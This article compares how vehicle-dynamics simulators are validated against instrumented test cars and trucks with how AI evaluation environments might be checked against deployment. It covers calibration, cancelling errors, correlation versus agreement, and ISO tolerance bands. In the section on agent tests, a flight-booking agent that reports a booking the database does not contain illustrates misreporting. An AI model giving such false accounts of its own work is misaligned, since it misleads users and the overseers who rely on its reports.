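# Testing whether AI evaluation environments predict deployment, using the methods that check vehicle simulators against test cars

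## Vehicle simulators, test cars and AI test environments

A vehicle-dynamics simulator is a computer program that calculates how a car moves when its driver steers, brakes or accelerates. Carmakers use these programs to develop suspensions, stability controls and driver assistance, because a simulated run costs far less than a day on a test track and anyone can repeat it exactly. To find out how far they can trust the program, engineers fit a real car with sensors, drive it through chosen manoeuvres and compare its recorded motion with what the program calculated.

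Developers of AI systems also test in artificial settings. Before releasing a language model or a robot, they run it in an evaluation environment, which consists of the prompts, tools, simulated people or simulated surroundings built for the test. They want to know how the system will behave in deployment, when real people use it or when it runs on real equipment. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of current AI testing, treats the gap between evaluation and deployment as a validity problem in its own right. Vehicle engineers have worked for decades on a similar problem with their simulators, and UN News (2026) reported new international rules on automated driving that require manufacturers' virtual testing tools to meet credibility criteria.

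### What the simulator computes and the test car records

A car turns because its tyres push sideways against the road. Kutluay (2012), in *Development and Demonstration of a Validation Methodology for Vehicle Lateral Dynamics Simulation*, describes the chain of causes. Inputs from the driver and the road produce forces where the tyre meets the surface, the suspension and steering carry those forces to the body, and the body accelerates according to its mass and inertia. A simulator works through this chain in small steps of time. The simplest version, the single-track model, goes back to 1940. It merges the two wheels of each axle into one and needs only two equations for cornering:

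- mass × sideways acceleration = front tyre force + rear tyre force
- yaw inertia × yaw acceleration = front tyre force × its distance from the centre of gravity − rear tyre force × its distance from the centre of gravity

Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis. At each step the program finds the angle between the direction a tyre points and the direction it travels, uses a tyre model to get the side force, solves the two equations, and updates the car's speed and heading. Kutluay's test car weighed 1,710 kg with its crew and equipment, so a turn at 0.4 g (0.4 times the acceleration of gravity) requires about 6,700 newtons of side force. The single-track model is usually valid up to about 0.4 g. Simulating harder cornering requires models with separate wheels and suspensions and many more parameters, some of which nobody can measure directly.

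The test car was a 2005 Opel Astra, driven on a disused airstrip in Germany. Its factory sensors recorded steering-wheel angle, yaw rate and lateral (sideways) acceleration, and an extra sensor at the rear bumper recorded speed. Kutluay fed the recorded steering and speed into the simulator and compared the simulated yaw rate and lateral acceleration with the car's measurements. Salaani, Rao and colleagues (2021) did much the same with a medium-sized truck for the US road-safety agency in *An Applied Review of Simulation Validation Approaches on a Vehicle Dynamics Model*, and also compared roll angle (how far the body leans).

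A car's deployment is ordinary driving, but simulators are checked against test cars on a track. A driver on a public road acts on an intention, such as overtaking or avoiding a pedestrian, and no two such events are alike. Kutluay therefore breaks the real event down into standard manoeuvres that a test driver can repeat, such as turning the wheel suddenly and holding it there. The measurements show how well the simulator matches the car on the track, but its accuracy on the road is still an inference, even in the field whose methods AI testers might want to copy.

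### What an AI evaluation environment contains

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines several useful terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task, and developers run several because a model's output varies between attempts. A grader is the program, model or person that judges the result. The transcript records everything that happened in the trial, and the outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends.

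In a chat test, the environment can be little more than text. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses as a baseline a set of OpenAI tests made up of prompts from real use that had led earlier models to misbehave. The new model answers each prompt, and a grader decides whether the answer contains, for example, sexual material that the rules forbid. In deployment, the same model answers whatever millions of people type. Because the developers picked the test prompts for their difficulty, the failure rate on them is not an estimate of the failure rate in deployment.

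Testing an agent that uses tools requires a more elaborate setting. Anthropic sketches a customer-support task in which the agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer, using tools to check the customer's identity, issue a refund up to a limit and send a confirmation. In such tests, a second language model, called a user simulator, often plays the customer. Graders check that the support ticket was resolved, the refund was processed, the exchange took no more than ten turns and the agent showed empathy. They have to check the outcome as well as the transcript, because a flight-booking agent, for example, can write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In deployment, the customer is real and the agent works with the company's own records, so a wrong refund costs money.

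The two examples also differ in whether anything reacts to the system. In an open-loop test, such as the single-reply chat test, the inputs are fixed in advance. A steering robot, for example, turns the wheel by a set amount whatever the car does. In a closed-loop test, a driver, user or surrounding world responds to the system. Examples include a driver who steers to stay on a marked path through a double lane change and a simulated customer who gets angrier when the agent stalls.

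Salaani and colleagues compare truck and simulator mainly in open loop, so the comparison tests only the vehicle model and not an automated driving system. They do not compare the truck's position in slow-steering tests, because a small early error in acceleration grows as the simulator adds it up over time. Position can be compared in closed loop, where something steers the vehicle back to its path. In conversations, feedback may well enlarge errors instead of correcting them, and Anthropic warns that an agent's mistakes can compound over many turns. Kutluay's double lane change test falls between the two designs. The human driver reacts on the track, but the simulator receives the recorded steering and cannot influence it. Replaying real conversations is similar in that a new model adds one reply to a recorded opening it could not influence.

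### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification checks that a program correctly computes what its designers specified. Validation compares the program's predictions with measurements of the real thing, for a stated purpose. Kutluay illustrates the difference with an example from Logan and colleagues. A program correctly adds 2 and 2 to get 4. If the real process multiplies its inputs, it also produces 4, so the program matches reality without representing it. With inputs of 3 and 3, the program gets 6 but the real process gives 9. One matching number is therefore weak evidence for a model, whether it is a car's yaw rate or an AI system's pass rate.

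Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits measured data. Salaani and colleagues calibrate the truck parameters they cannot measure directly. Kutluay discourages such tuning and accepts it only if the engineers validate on separate data, because the tuning itself produces part of the fit. If a company rewrites its simulated customers until an agent's test scores match last month's support records, it has calibrated the environment. To validate it, the company would need records it did not use in the rewriting, preferably including some from a different agent.

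Heydinger and colleagues (1990), in *A Methodology for Validating Vehicle Dynamics Simulations*, defined validation as showing that predicted and measured responses agree within a specified operating range and to a specified accuracy. Both limits matter because a simulator may be accurate in gentle cornering but get steadily worse as the tyres near their limit. Salaani and colleagues point out that a simulator's success with steering and braking does not show that it will be accurate over potholes. A simulator's domain of validity is the set of conditions in which it has been shown to agree with reality. Kutluay interprets "valid" as "not invalid", meaning that the model has so far passed the tests its users set for it.

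Bernard and Clover (1994), in *Validation of Computer Simulations of Vehicle Dynamics*, described validation more loosely, as gaining confidence that the calculations give useful insight into the vehicle. They broke the process into three questions:

1. Is the model suitable for the vehicle and the manoeuvre?
2. Do the equations in the program reproduce the model faithfully?
3. Are the input values reasonable?

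All three apply loosely to AI tests. Suitability concerns what the environment includes and leaves out. Most agent tests stop after a set time or number of steps, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists such limits among the threats to the tests' relevance. It cites work by Folkerts and colleagues on cybersecurity tests, where scores kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) the model could process, up to 50 million. A test with a small token budget would then underestimate an agent that is deployed without that limit.

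Faithful computation, which Kutluay calls verification, concerns whether the tasks and graders do what their designers meant. Anthropic describes a coding benchmark in which some tasks did not specify where to save a file but the grader looked in one particular place, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found faults in the tasks or grading of seven out of ten widely used agent benchmarks. Evaluators can find such errors without comparing the benchmark with deployment, and it makes sense to remove them before attempting that comparison.

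The input values of an AI test are its documents, prompts and user profiles. *WorkWorlds* (2026) shows that the choice of materials can change a score by almost nine percentage points. It tested three agents on the same eight office tasks, first with company materials that predated the tasks, then with materials that experts had selected for them. The pass rate rose from 68.0% to 76.7% because agents found the relevant evidence more often. Once they had found it, they did about equally well in both settings. The study used only eight tasks and did not measure real use, so it cannot establish which pass rate is closer to the one in deployment.

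Kutluay recounts another objection by Bernard and Clover to the 1990 method: if engineers accept any error within the scatter of the measurements, they can miss a real mistake. For example, a simulator with the wrong height for the centre of gravity may predict yaw rate and lateral acceleration acceptably but misjudge how weight shifts between the left and right wheels, which determines whether a vehicle rolls over. Kutluay answers that engineers who care about rollover should have included weight transfer among the compared quantities from the start. That seems right, but it assumes that they know beforehand which quantities will matter. This is harder to know for AI systems, whose failures often surprise their developers.

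### Two meanings of correlation

Vehicle engineers usually use "correlation" to mean that a simulator's signals match the car's, ideally within a stated tolerance. In statistics, the Pearson correlation, r, instead measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Any upward-sloping line gives r = 1, even if the scores don't match.

Take three AI systems and a test that always gives half the true failure rate:

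| System | Real failures per 1,000 uses | Test result per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 5 |

The correlation r is the covariance of the two columns (a measure of how they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Halving every test result halves both the covariance and one of the standard deviations, so the factor cancels and r is exactly 1. The test ranks the three systems correctly but gives half of each one's real failure rate. A developer can use it to choose the safest system, but one who refuses to release anything that fails more than 4 times in 1,000 will release system B, which fails 3 times in the test and 6 in deployment. Using a logarithmic scale doesn't help, because halving then subtracts the same amount from every score and r is still 1.

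If the factor is known and constant, evaluators can correct for it by doubling every result. But they have to measure real failures to learn the factor, and they need reason to think it will hold for the next system.

In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) showed that two sets of measurements can correlate strongly without agreeing. Skinfold callipers measure a double thickness of fat, so plotting their readings against half those readings gives r = 1, although the values differ by a factor of two. Bland and Altman also compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94, yet the smaller meter could read about 80 litres per minute below the larger one or 76 above it, too much for clinical use. The correlation was high partly because r depends on how varied the sample is,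 and theirs ranged from 178 to 656 litres per minute. When the true values are close together, r can be low even if the test is accurate. If three systems really fail 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 times per 1,000 uses and a test gives 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0, then r is −1, although no result is off by more than 4%.

AI tests can predict rankings well even when they predict the actual values badly. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* examined whether a subset of tasks can predict agents' scores on a full benchmark. On one benchmark of web tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed above 0.90, but the predicted scores were less accurate than assigning every agent the average score. That study compared one set of test scores with another, whereas Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with real use. They found r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across several kinds of misbehaviour and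 several models, but for one behaviour they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2.

Saying that an AI test "correlates with deployment" can therefore mean that the test ranks systems in the right order, predicts whether a new model will fail more or less often than the last, or gives failure rates close to those in deployment. The question is which of these kinds of agreement anyone has shown for AI tests, and for which systems and conditions.

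## Measuring the car and building the model

Before engineers can compare a simulator with a car, they need a record of the car's motion and an estimate of how much that record varies across repeated tests. They also need a model whose parameters did not come from the same record.

### Instruments and controlled inputs

A test car usually carries an inertial unit, whose accelerometers and rotation sensors measure how the car's body accelerates and turns in all three directions. Many teams now add a satellite receiver for position and speed. Other sensors record the driver's steering and pedal inputs.

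In *Experimental Testing of a 1994 Ford Taurus for NADSdyna Validation*, Chrstos and Grygier describe an unusually thorough programme that supplied data for checking a US government driving simulator. They recorded data from more than 40 sensors in nearly 600 runs, covering 75 combinations of manoeuvre and test condition. They measured the car body's motion and its height above the road, forces in the steering linkage and pressure in the brake lines. To trace the car's path through two slow turns, they chalked the tyres and measured the marks on the asphalt.

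A driver cannot repeatedly turn the steering wheel by exactly the same amount, so the team fitted an adjustable mechanical stop that blocked it at a chosen angle, repeatable to about 1 degree. A compressed-air ram pressed the brake pedal with a force repeatable to about 6 newtons. Before each outing, the team weighed the car at every wheel, measured the tyre tread depth and checked the distance sensor on a course of known length. The car's mass varied by more than 70 kg over the programme, about 4% of the total, so anyone simulating a run needs the mass from that day. AI developers similarly need to track any changes to a model's instructions or tools while they collect records of its real use.

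### From raw signals to comparable curves

The raw signals contain vibration and electrical noise. Chrstos and Grygier removed most of it with a filter that suppresses changes faster than about 10 cycles per second, and ran the filter in both directions so that it would not delay the signal. Their rotation sensors also drifted slowly, so they averaged the readings from the straight driving before each manoeuvre and subtracted that average from the whole run. Filtering can change the height of a peak, so Kutluay insists on processing the simulated and measured signals the same way.

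Engineers also have to correct for the position of the sensor. The simulator calculates acceleration at the car's centre of gravity, but the accelerometer may sit somewhere else. *Test-driven full vehicle modelling for ADAS algorithm development* gives the geometry for separating the body's motions. For lateral acceleration it comes to:

sensor reading = acceleration at the centre of gravity + (distance ahead of it × yaw acceleration) − (vertical offset × roll acceleration)

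If an accelerometer sits half a metre ahead of the centre of gravity and the car enters a turn with a yaw acceleration of 1 rad/s², it reads 0.5 m/s² too high. This error disappears once the turn is steady, so engineers could easily mistake it for a fault in the simulator's response to quick steering. Body lean causes a separate error, because a tilted accelerometer also measures part of gravity. A lean of 3 degrees adds another 0.5 m/s² for as long as the car leans.

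The runs must also be put on a common time scale before engineers can average them point by point. Each signal from Kutluay's car had its own time stamps, so Kutluay interpolated them all to steps of 0.01 seconds and set time zero at the moment when the steering wheel reached half its final angle. If the runs peak at slightly different moments, the averaged curve has a lower peak than the runs typically do, so Kutluay also calculated the peak of each run separately.

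Finally, the simulator has to receive the same inputs as the real car. Salaani and Heydinger (2000), in *Model Validation of The 1997 Jeep Cherokee*, averaged the steering, braking and throttle inputs over repeated runs and fed these averages to the simulator. The recorder had taken 100 samples per second and the simulator needed 250, so they interpolated between samples.

### Why repeated runs differ

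Even with a steering stop and a brake ram, no two runs are identical. A gust of wind may push the car, or a tyre may cross a patch of road with less grip. Chrstos and Grygier repeated most of their open-loop tests up to ten times, averaged the results and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the mean:

half-width of the interval = t × s ÷ √n

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, n is the number of runs and t is a statistical factor that is larger when there are fewer runs. In a gentle turn, ten runs gave the mean lateral acceleration to within about 0.05 m/s². For ten runs t is 2.26, so s must have been about 0.07 m/s². With the same scatter and only two runs, t would be 12.7 and the half-width about 0.63 m/s², more than a third of the measured acceleration. A single run gives no estimate of scatter. The interval describes only the mean, and individual runs vary more widely.

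Chrstos and Grygier argue that nobody can judge a simulator more precisely than the measurements allow. If the measured roll angle is uncertain by 1 degree, a prediction within 1 degree is as good as the test can show. This rule makes a less careful experiment easier for a simulator to pass, as Kutluay's results illustrate. In ten sudden turns at 70 km/h, the car's yaw rate peaked after 0.319 seconds on average, with a 95% interval from 0.238 to 0.400. The simulated peak came at 0.385 seconds, about a fifth late, but passed because it fell within the interval. Kutluay's driver had turned the wheel without a mechanical stop, which probably widened the interval.

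More runs help average out random scatter, but near the limit of grip they also change the car. The tyres slide, heat up and lose rubber, so their condition is different by the tenth run. An average over the ten runs then includes a steady drift as well as the scatter. Brakes heat up too, so Chrstos and Grygier drove the car for a few minutes between braking runs to cool the brakes. Fitting new tyres can also change the results. Kutluay cites work by Arndt and colleagues in which switching between two tyres from the same manufacturer, both approved for the same vehicle, changed its lateral response to steering by up to 33%. The Taurus team bought all its tyres from one production batch.

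For some manoeuvres, engineers have no repeated runs to average. In a double lane change, the driver reacts to the car and steers differently each time, so Chrstos and Grygier did not repeat the test under the same conditions. Salaani and Heydinger also made only one run of each lane change and did no statistical analysis. Neither study therefore estimated the scatter for the manoeuvre closest to real driving. The problem is harder for AI evaluators, who can run a model many times on the same customer message but cannot have the customer repeat the original conversation.

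Repeating a test also cannot expose an error that is the same in every run. In *Vehicle Dynamics Validation for Real-Time Simulation*, Allen, Lee and colleagues (2001) compared a simulator with a sport utility vehicle whose driver slowly tightened a turn. Lateral acceleration and yaw rate matched reasonably well, but the roll angles clearly differed. The measured roll angle rose in a straight line and then abruptly stopped rising, although the lateral acceleration that causes roll had levelled off smoothly. They suspected the height sensors, but also considered that the model might be missing some flexibility between body and frame. A disagreement can come from the measurements or the model, and in AI tests it can likewise arise because a grader misreads the real conversations.

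Industrial practice has been looser than these papers suggest. Kutluay's dissertation reports interviews with simulation experts at three unnamed carmakers. Two of the companies considered a single run enough if the curve looked normal. The third had a written procedure that included statistics, but its experts still looked for a "reasonable fit" without a numerical limit. One company ignored any discrepancy that its test drivers could not feel. AI testers should borrow from the best published work in vehicle engineering, because these companies' ordinary practice was not much stricter than that of AI testers.

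### Building the model from its parts

When a simulated car turns too sharply, the cause could be the tyres, the suspension, the steering, the mass or a mistake in the measurements. Salaani and Heydinger first check each subsystem separately. They call it "hopeless" to search for the cause in the vehicle as a whole, because the subsystems interact in too many ways.

The most important component is the tyre. A tyre machine loads it and sets its slip angle (its angle to the direction of travel) while sensors measure the forces. Allen and colleagues fit their tyre model to such data and warn that the measurements must cover the range in which engineers will use the simulator. Simulating a car at the limit of grip requires data at large slip angles and at loads beyond the tyre's design load, because hard cornering shifts weight onto the outer wheels.

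A suspension rig moves the wheels up and down and applies forces to them to measure how stiff the springs are and how far the wheels tilt or steer as they move. Scales under the four wheels measure the car's mass and how it is distributed, and an inertia rig measures how strongly the body resists rotation. Carmakers usually have access to this equipment, but many of their suppliers do not.

Engineers simulate whole manoeuvres only after that. They usually start with slow steering, in which the car stays close to equilibrium, then move on to sudden steering and finally to something like a lane change. For the Jeep, Salaani and Heydinger also used a steering pulse lasting about 0.2 seconds. A short pulse contains a wide range of frequencies, so one test can show how strongly and how late the car responds to both slow and fast steering. The simulator generally agreed with the Jeep, but above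 about 1.6 cycles per second the real vehicle behaved in a more complicated way than the model. Such a difference can be easy to miss when the response is plotted against time.

For extreme manoeuvres, Salaani and Heydinger expected the simulator to predict only trends or roughly similar values. Earlier work on the Taurus had produced similar results. In *Evaluation of VDANL and VDM RoAD for Predicting the Vehicle Dynamics*, Chrstos and Heydinger (1997) tested two simulators using parameters and road data from a separate measurement programme. Both simulators predicted the car's behaviour well in gentle driving and got the trends right in harder cornering, where a car no longer responds in proportion to the steering.

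Much of this method comes from *A Methodology for Validating Vehicle Dynamics Simulations*, which compared measurements from four vehicles with predictions from two existing simulators. The tests included constant steering, braking in a straight line and in a turn, double lane changes, and steering back and forth at increasing speed, all at several levels of severity. According to Chrstos and Grygier, the work was part of a project to rank the US road-safety agency's simulators.

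Using several vehicles and more than one simulator helps locate errors. If one simulator is wrong about all four vehicles, the error is probably in its equations. If both simulators are wrong about the same vehicle, engineers should first check that vehicle's parameters and sensors. A companion paper, *Validation of vehicle stability and control simulations* (Heydinger, Garrott and colleagues, 1990), presents the approach as a method for simulations of physical systems in general and applies it to vehicles. An AI evaluator could do the same by running several models through several test environments and comparing all the results with real use.

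### Deciding the criteria before building

Kutluay organises the work with the V-model, a project plan that the German defence ministry first used for software. On the left arm of the V, the team writes requirements for the whole product, then its subsystems, then individual parts. It builds the product at the bottom of the V. On the right arm, it tests the parts first and the whole product last, checking each level against the requirements written for it.

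For a vehicle simulator, the team first chooses the standard manoeuvres to represent real driving, the quantities to compare and the largest acceptable error. That limit combines the scatter of the measurements with an allowance for engineering judgement. The team records these choices in a requirements document before anyone builds the model. If the finished model fails, the team looks for a narrower range in which it is still useful.

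Writing the criteria first protects against what Kutluay calls "model cooking", or tailoring a model to produce the results a customer expects. It also makes it harder for a team to stop at the first encouraging graph, and forces engineers to think about the method of comparison. Kutluay criticises a study by Hu that judged a suspension model by plotting its motion against time, although suspensions need to be compared by frequency.

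Kutluay demonstrates only the top level of the scheme, the validation of the whole vehicle. Kutluay started with a ready-made model of an Opel Zafira and replaced the relevant values with those of the Astra. The engine and transmission settings stayed the same because the test manoeuvres took place at constant speed. That was a sensible simplification, but it means these tests could not support any claim about acceleration.

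### Tuned parameters and cancelling errors

When a simulator matches a real car, the match is stronger evidence that the simulator is accurate if its parameters were measured on a rig than if they were calibrated. For example, engineers might measure a tyre's stiffness on a tyre machine, put the value into the simulator and find that the simulated turn matches the real one. They used no data from that turn to build the model, so the two turns could have differed.

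*Test-driven full vehicle modelling for ADAS algorithm development* argues for estimating parameters from driving tests, because suppliers can do this without expensive rigs and the values reflect how the components work together on the road. The study used driving data to estimate the axis around which the body rolls, and the result was close to the axis measured on a suspension rig. This is good evidence because the estimate used no rig data. The study's comparison of the whole model with a car in a gradually tightening turn is weaker evidence, since the tyre parameters came from the same type of manoeuvre. A second comparison, in which the driver steered from side to side, is stronger evidence than the first.

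The main danger of tuning is that one error can hide another. Take an invented car whose brakes need 0.2 seconds to act and then slow it by 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The car needs 44 metres to stop from 20 m/s (72 km/h). Someone enters the delay as 0.6 seconds by mistake, and the simulator predicts 52 metres. The engineers assume that the simulated brakes are too weak and strengthen them until the deceleration is 6.25 m/s². The simulator now predicts exactly 44 metres.

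| Initial speed | Real car | Tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 12 m | 14 m |
| 20 m/s | 44 m | 44 m |
| 30 m/s | 96 m | 90 m |

The tuned simulator would match ten more stops from 20 m/s. Its error shows up in a stop from 30 m/s, where the simulated car needs 6 metres less than the real one. The validation data therefore have to come from different conditions than the tuning data. Measuring the brake delay directly would also have revealed the error, as would comparing deceleration as well as distance.

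Errors can cancel in many more ways in real models. Kutluay describes how a wrong spring stiffness and a wrong tyre value could cancel when the car drives straight ahead, and warns that no set of manoeuvres is guaranteed to separate them. Engineers who set road friction from the test car's own data can also mask errors elsewhere in the model. As an example of good practice, Kutluay cites *Validation and Enhancement of a Heavy Truck Simulation Model* (Mcnaull, Guenther and colleagues, 2010), which corrected its model using steady cornering and then tested it in a manoeuvre with changing steering.

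Errors can cancel in the same way in a test of a customer-support agent. Simulated customers may explain their problems more clearly than real ones, which raises the pass rate, while a grader that is too strict lowers it. If the company adjusts the grader until the pass rate matches the one in deployment, the two errors cancel for that agent. A new agent that handles muddled requests better would do better in deployment, but its test score might not change, because the simulated customers never make muddled requests. To find the problem, the company would have to compare the simulated messages with real ones and check the grader separately against human judgements.

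## Scoring a simulator against the road

No simulator reproduces a vehicle's measured motion exactly, so engineers need a rule for how much difference to accept. Salaani and colleagues applied three rules to one simulated truck, compared the curves by eye, and checked them against simple physics. Someone has to choose the tolerances for each rule, and a simulator that passes for one quantity can be clearly wrong about another.

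### The truck and its model

The vehicle was a 2017 International 4300, a two-axle truck with air brakes, loaded to almost 11.8 tonnes. The team drove it in three kinds of test:

| Test | Speed | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly increasing steer | 48 km/h | 3 left, 3 right |
| Full braking | 48 km/h | 6 |
| Full braking | 97 km/h | 6 |
| J-turn | 32 to 65 km/h | 18 left, 18 right |

In the slowly increasing steer test, the truck holds its speed while the steering wheel turns at a steady 13.5 degrees per second, until the tyres approach the limit of their grip. In the braking test, the driver brakes as hard as possible to a standstill. In the J-turn, the driver enters a tight curve from a straight and tries to stay in the lane, going a little faster each time. Each test needed only one simulator run, because the simulator gives practically the same output for the same input.

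The team had few measurements of the truck's components, so the model's parameters came from several places:

| Source | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Measured on the truck | Mass, load on each wheel, steering ratio |
| Borrowed from similar vehicles or tyres | Height of the centre of gravity, resistance to rotation, spring stiffness, starting values for the tyres |
| Software supplier's defaults | Shock absorbers, engine and transmission, air resistance |
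| Adjusted to fit the test data | Tyre stiffness and grip, suspension flexibility, stops that limit body lean, brake torque |

Some of the height and rotation data came from a 2006 Volvo tractor with three axles. For the brakes, the team connected the simulator to a test bench with real air-brake hardware, but still adjusted the brake torque until the simulated stops came closer to the measured ones. The team also set the suspension stops to match the largest measured roll angle. Agreement on stopping distance and largest roll angle is therefore partly a result of calibration.

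The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) forbids such adjustments in standard 19364, which covers steady cornering. Engineers may adapt the model to test conditions such as road friction, but they may not manipulate its input data to improve the match. The truck model would probably not qualify under this rule, but Salaani and colleagues mainly wanted to compare the scoring methods, and a rough model is good enough for that.

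### Checks before scoring

In a steady turn, three of the measured quantities are linked:

lateral acceleration = yaw rate × speed

The yaw rate has to be in radians per second. At 48 km/h (13.3 m/s), a truck that turns at 20 degrees per second (0.35 radians per second) must have a lateral acceleration of about 4.7 m/s², the product of its speed and yaw rate. If the recorded values don't satisfy this equation, a sensor is wrong or someone forgot to correct for the sensor's position or the lean of the truck's body. If the simulated values don't satisfy it, the simulator's equations are wrong. Salaani and colleagues found correlations between the two sides of the equation of above 0.99 in all six truck runs and 1.0 in the simulator.

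The team also plotted the two sides against each other. The slope of that plot reveals errors by a constant factor, such as a yaw sensor that always reads 10% too high, which a correlation can't detect. AI evaluators can run similar checks on their records of real use. For example, the number of refunds that a grader counts in an agent's conversations should equal the number in the company's accounts.

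The team also compared gradients, which describe how strongly the truck responds in gentle turns, where its response is still proportional to the steering. The real truck gained an average of 0.597 m/s² of lateral acceleration per degree of steering at the road wheels, and the simulated truck gained the same amount. The yaw response differed by less than 1%. The roll response matched less closely. The simulated truck leaned by 5.4 degrees per g of lateral acceleration, which is about 13% above the average of the six real runs and outside their range of 4.6 to 5.1.

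Salaani and colleagues nevertheless describe the roll predictions as accurate. In absolute terms they are, since a difference of 0.6 degrees per g is less than 0.2 degrees in a turn at 0.3 g. But an engineer using the simulator to predict when a truck will roll over should investigate a 13% error in how far it leans.

### The confidence interval

The oldest of the three scores goes back to *A Methodology for Validating Vehicle Dynamics Simulations*. The engineers calculate the 95% confidence interval of the mean, as Chrstos and Grygier did for the Taurus, at every moment of the manoeuvre. The simulator passes wherever

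|simulated value − mean measured value| ≤ t × s ÷ √n

The symbols t, s and n mean the same as in the Taurus tests. Salaani and colleagues recommend at least ten runs but had only three in each direction, so they present the result as a demonstration. The interval extends 0.72 standard deviations either side of the mean with ten runs, and 2.48 with three. For the same truck and the same scatter, using three runs instead of ten therefore makes the simulator's target about three and a half times as wide.

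The simulated lateral acceleration, yaw rate and roll angle stayed inside this wide interval up to about 0.5 g. Above that, the simulated truck's speed left the interval and its motion no longer matched.

Wide scatter makes this score easy to pass, as Kutluay's results showed. But with many repeats, the interval becomes so narrow that even a very good simulator falls outside it, because no model is perfect. The interval shows whether the data are sufficient to distinguish the simulator from the vehicle. To judge whether the difference is small enough for some purpose, engineers also need a tolerance that doesn't depend on the number of runs.

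### The ISO band

ISO 19364 supplies such a tolerance. The engineers plot the simulated steering-wheel angle against lateral acceleration, and do the same for roll angle and for sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction a vehicle points and the direction it travels. Around each simulated curve they draw a band, and the measurements from at least three real runs have to fall inside it. The width of the band comes from a simple formula:

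tolerance = offset + gain × size of the simulated value

The offset is a fixed allowance and the gain adds a percentage. At 4 m/s², the tolerance for lateral acceleration is 0.1 + 0.06 × 4 = 0.34 m/s². The other quantities work the same way:

| Quantity | Offset | Gain | Example value | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral acceleration | 0.1 m/s² | 0.06 | 4 m/s² | 0.34 m/s² |
| Steering-wheel angle | 5° | 0.03 | 140° | 9.2° |
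| Sideslip angle | 0.3° | 0.04 | 2° | 0.38° |
| Roll angle | 0.2° | 0.02 | 2° | 0.24° |

Each plot involves two quantities, so the engineers combine their tolerances according to the slope of the curve at that point.

The offset matters most near zero. If the tolerance were only a percentage, a simulator that predicts a lean of 0.05 degrees when the truck leans 0.1 degrees would fail, although a difference that small has no practical importance. AI failure rates are often close to zero, so this part of the method seems worth copying. A company could, for instance, accept a difference of 2 failures per 100,000 conversations plus 20% of the rate in the test. If the test gives 10 failures per 100,000, the rate in deployment would have to be between 6 and 14. The company should choose these numbers based on how large a difference would change its decision about release.

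The truck's measurements stayed inside the steering band up to a lateral acceleration of 5.18 m/s² in one direction and 5.25 m/s² in the other, or about 0.53 g. Roll angle stayed inside its band up to 6 m/s², but the adjusted suspension stops may have helped. It passed even though the roll gradient was 13% too high, because the band's offset is larger than the error in gentle turns.

Salaani and colleagues had not measured sideslip, so they compared yaw rate instead and derived its tolerance from the one for lateral acceleration. This tolerance allows an error of 0.44 degrees per second plus 13%, or about 3 degrees per second when the yaw rate is 20 degrees per second. The simulated truck passed easily, but the tolerance is so wide that passing is weak evidence of accuracy. ISO 19364 also applies only to passenger cars. Its counterpart for heavy vehicles, ISO 19585 (ISO, 2019), compares gradients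 as well as curves.

Salaani and colleagues point out that the limits of the band are subjective. The limits do not come from the physics of the vehicle or from any study of how large an error drivers, or the designers of a safety system, can tolerate. The method is objective in the sense that, once the limits are fixed, any two engineers will reach the same verdict from the same data.

### The distribution of errors

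The third score uses no built-in tolerance. At every point of the manoeuvre, the engineers subtract the simulated value from the average of the real runs. They then calculate how many of these errors are smaller than some limit e:

F(e) = number of points with an error of at most e ÷ total number of points

Statisticians call F the empirical cumulative distribution function. Engineers can read it in two directions. They can ask how large e must be to cover 95% of the points, or choose a limit and ask what share of the points it covers. For lateral acceleration in left turns, Salaani and colleagues obtained these results:

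| Range of lateral acceleration | Limit that covers 90% of points | Limit that covers 95% | Points with an error below 0.2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 0.145 m/s² | 0.163 m/s² | 96.4% |
| Up to 0.4 g | 0.181 m/s² | 0.231 m/s² | 92.7% |
| Up to 0.5 g | 0.209 m/s² | 0.268 m/s² | 89.0% |

Up to 0.5 g, 95% of the yaw rate errors were below about 1.1 degrees per second and 95% of the roll errors were below 0.23 degrees. Errors were slightly smaller in right turns.

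The team favours this score because it works for any quantity and shows the size of the error. They suggest that engineers should not trust a simulator for a quantity if fewer than 90% of the points fall within the chosen limit. By that standard, left turns up to 0.5 g just fail with a limit of 0.2 m/s², although the team's summary counts this range as a pass at 90% and a failure at 95%. A slightly larger limit would have produced a clear pass, and each team that uses this method still has to choose its own limit.

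Salaani and colleagues call these percentages probabilities, but 95% means that the simulated curve was close to the average of three real curves at 95% of the points. It does not mean that the simulator will be accurate in 95% of future turns. Neighbouring points are a fraction of a second apart and have nearly the same error, so a thousand points provide far less information than a thousand separate turns.

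Each row of the table also includes the gentler driving in the rows above it, which hides how quickly the simulator gets worse. If the truck spent equal time in each tenth of a g, four fifths of the points in the last row come from the range up to 0.4 g. For the total to fall from 92.7% to 89.0%, only about 74% of the points between 0.4 and 0.5 g would then have an error below 0.2 m/s². An engineer who wants to simulate hard cornering should score that range separately. Likewise, if four fifths of an AI agent's test cases are easy, good average agreement with real use can hide poor agreement on the hard ones.

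### Why the agreement ended at 0.5 g

All three scores put the truck model's limit at roughly 0.5 g. The team recommends the model for cornering up to 0.4 g, allows limited use up to 0.5 g and advises against using it beyond that. Because all three scores use the same six runs, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate runs would be. Anything unusual about the truck or the track that day would have affected every score.

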